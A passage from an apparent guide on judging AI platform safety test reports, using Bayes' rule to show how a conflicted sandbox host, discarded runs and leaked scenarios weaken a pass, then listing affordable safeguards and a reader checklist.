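Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change a reader's mind. The reader starts with the odds that the platform is safe and multiplies them by the chance of the result if the platform is safe, divided by the chance of the same result if it is unsafe. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a sound test passes 95% of safe platforms and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a platform is safe by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. A reader who began with a 50% estimate that the platform is safe, or odds of 1 to 1, would end with odds of 4.75 to 1, or about 83%.

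Now suppose that R's position forces a pass in 30% of tests, whatever the agent does. The other 70% work normally. The chances of a pass become:

Safe platform: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.965

Unsafe platform: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

The factor falls to 0.965 / 0.44 ≈ 2.2, which leaves the reader about 69% confident that the platform is safe. A pass is still evidence of safety, but it is much weaker.

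A published failure keeps its full weight. Failures occur only in the 70% of tests that work normally, so the chance of one is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 for an unsafe platform and 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 for a safe one. The ratio is 16, the same as for a sound test, so a failure lowers the reader's probability that the platform is safe from 50% to about 6%. This assumes that the tie never causes a failure, which is reasonable because R gains nothing from one.

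Nobody knows whether 30% is right, and the true figure probably varies a lot between companies. The table shows how much the answer depends on this figure.

| Share of tests in which the tie forces a pass | Factor for a pass | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

A reader can also work backwards from a decision. A customer who starts out 50% sure and wants to be at least 75% sure before buying can rely on the pass only if the tie forces a pass in fewer than about 15% of tests. That may be easy to believe if T has its own copy of the logs and a full list of runs, but it is much harder to believe if S had the only copy and discarded 12 runs.

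A pass in an unrelated sandbox helps the reader more than arguing about the right percentage. If the second test is sound and its errors are independent of the first test's, a pass multiplies the odds by another 4.75, which raises the reader's 69% to about 91%. The two passes together multiply the odds by about 10.4.

Using the same scenarios in both sandboxes removes that independence. An unsafe platform may pass the first test because none of the 50 scenarios tests its weakness, and it will then probably pass the same 50 elsewhere. In the extreme case, the same scenarios give the same result in every honest sandbox. The second pass then shows only that the platform could pass without help from S, and the probability rises to about 83% instead of 91%.

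The problem is worse if the platform passed the first test because R gave the scenarios to P's engineers. The platform keeps the engineers' fixes, so it passes again in the unrelated sandbox. If every forced pass happened this way, repeating the test would add no information and the reader would stay at 69%. T should therefore use at least some new scenarios in the second sandbox, even if this makes the two results harder to compare.

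### What a small company can afford

The least expensive safeguards mostly take T's time. A small company can afford R's recusal, a registered plan, scenarios kept on T's server and a report on every run. Letting T choose the settings adds little to S's costs unless T asks for much longer runs or a more realistic environment.

Sending T a copy of the logs is also affordable. The second record that Dai and colleagues built needed about 230 lines of standard code, plus a short set of rules for each log format. In one set of runs, it used 2.8 times as much storage as the logs it checked, but text logs from 50 runs are usually small, so the main expense would be an engineer's time.

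Repeating the full test elsewhere may be too expensive because T has to rebuild the environment. Repeating 10 or 15 runs with new scenarios is a reasonable compromise if readers know it will miss small distortions. The software from Buscemi and colleagues is free and can run on T's own machines, but its tamper-evident logging so far covers only two components.

Companies in the EU may also be able to use an AI regulatory sandbox. Every member state must set one up by August 2027, and start-ups and small firms get free access to its core activities. In a pilot that Buscemi and colleagues describe, an outside institute tested an Italian start-up's chatbot and found that some attacks got past its safeguards. The developers added protections, and the chatbot did better in a later run. However, not every regulatory sandbox will include technical testing, and a small company that needs a result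 this month can't wait for one.

A small company can't set up a neutral operator alone, but it could use one founded by other organisations. If P can pay for only one safeguard beyond the cheap ones, a short repeat of the test in an unrelated sandbox is probably the best choice, because it is the only one that produces evidence R doesn't control.

### A checklist for readers

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by public bodies that study AI testing, advises evaluators to report enough for readers to understand and trust their results. A reader of a report on a hosted test can check the following points in order:

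1. Look for a failure. If the report contains one, take it seriously whatever ties the companies have.
2. Find out who hosted the test and who headed that company at the time. If the report doesn't say, check the company register or ask the tester.
3. Compare the number of runs started with the number reported. Count unexplained runs as failures and see whether the conclusion changes.
4. Check who besides the sandbox provider held the logs, and whether anyone outside that company recorded the runs independently. If nobody did, treat a pass as weak evidence.
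5. Check whether the tester registered its rules for failures and repeats before the first run.
6. Find out who chose the settings, and who could read the scenarios before the runs.
7. Look for a repeat in an unrelated sandbox, and give it more weight if the tester used new scenarios.
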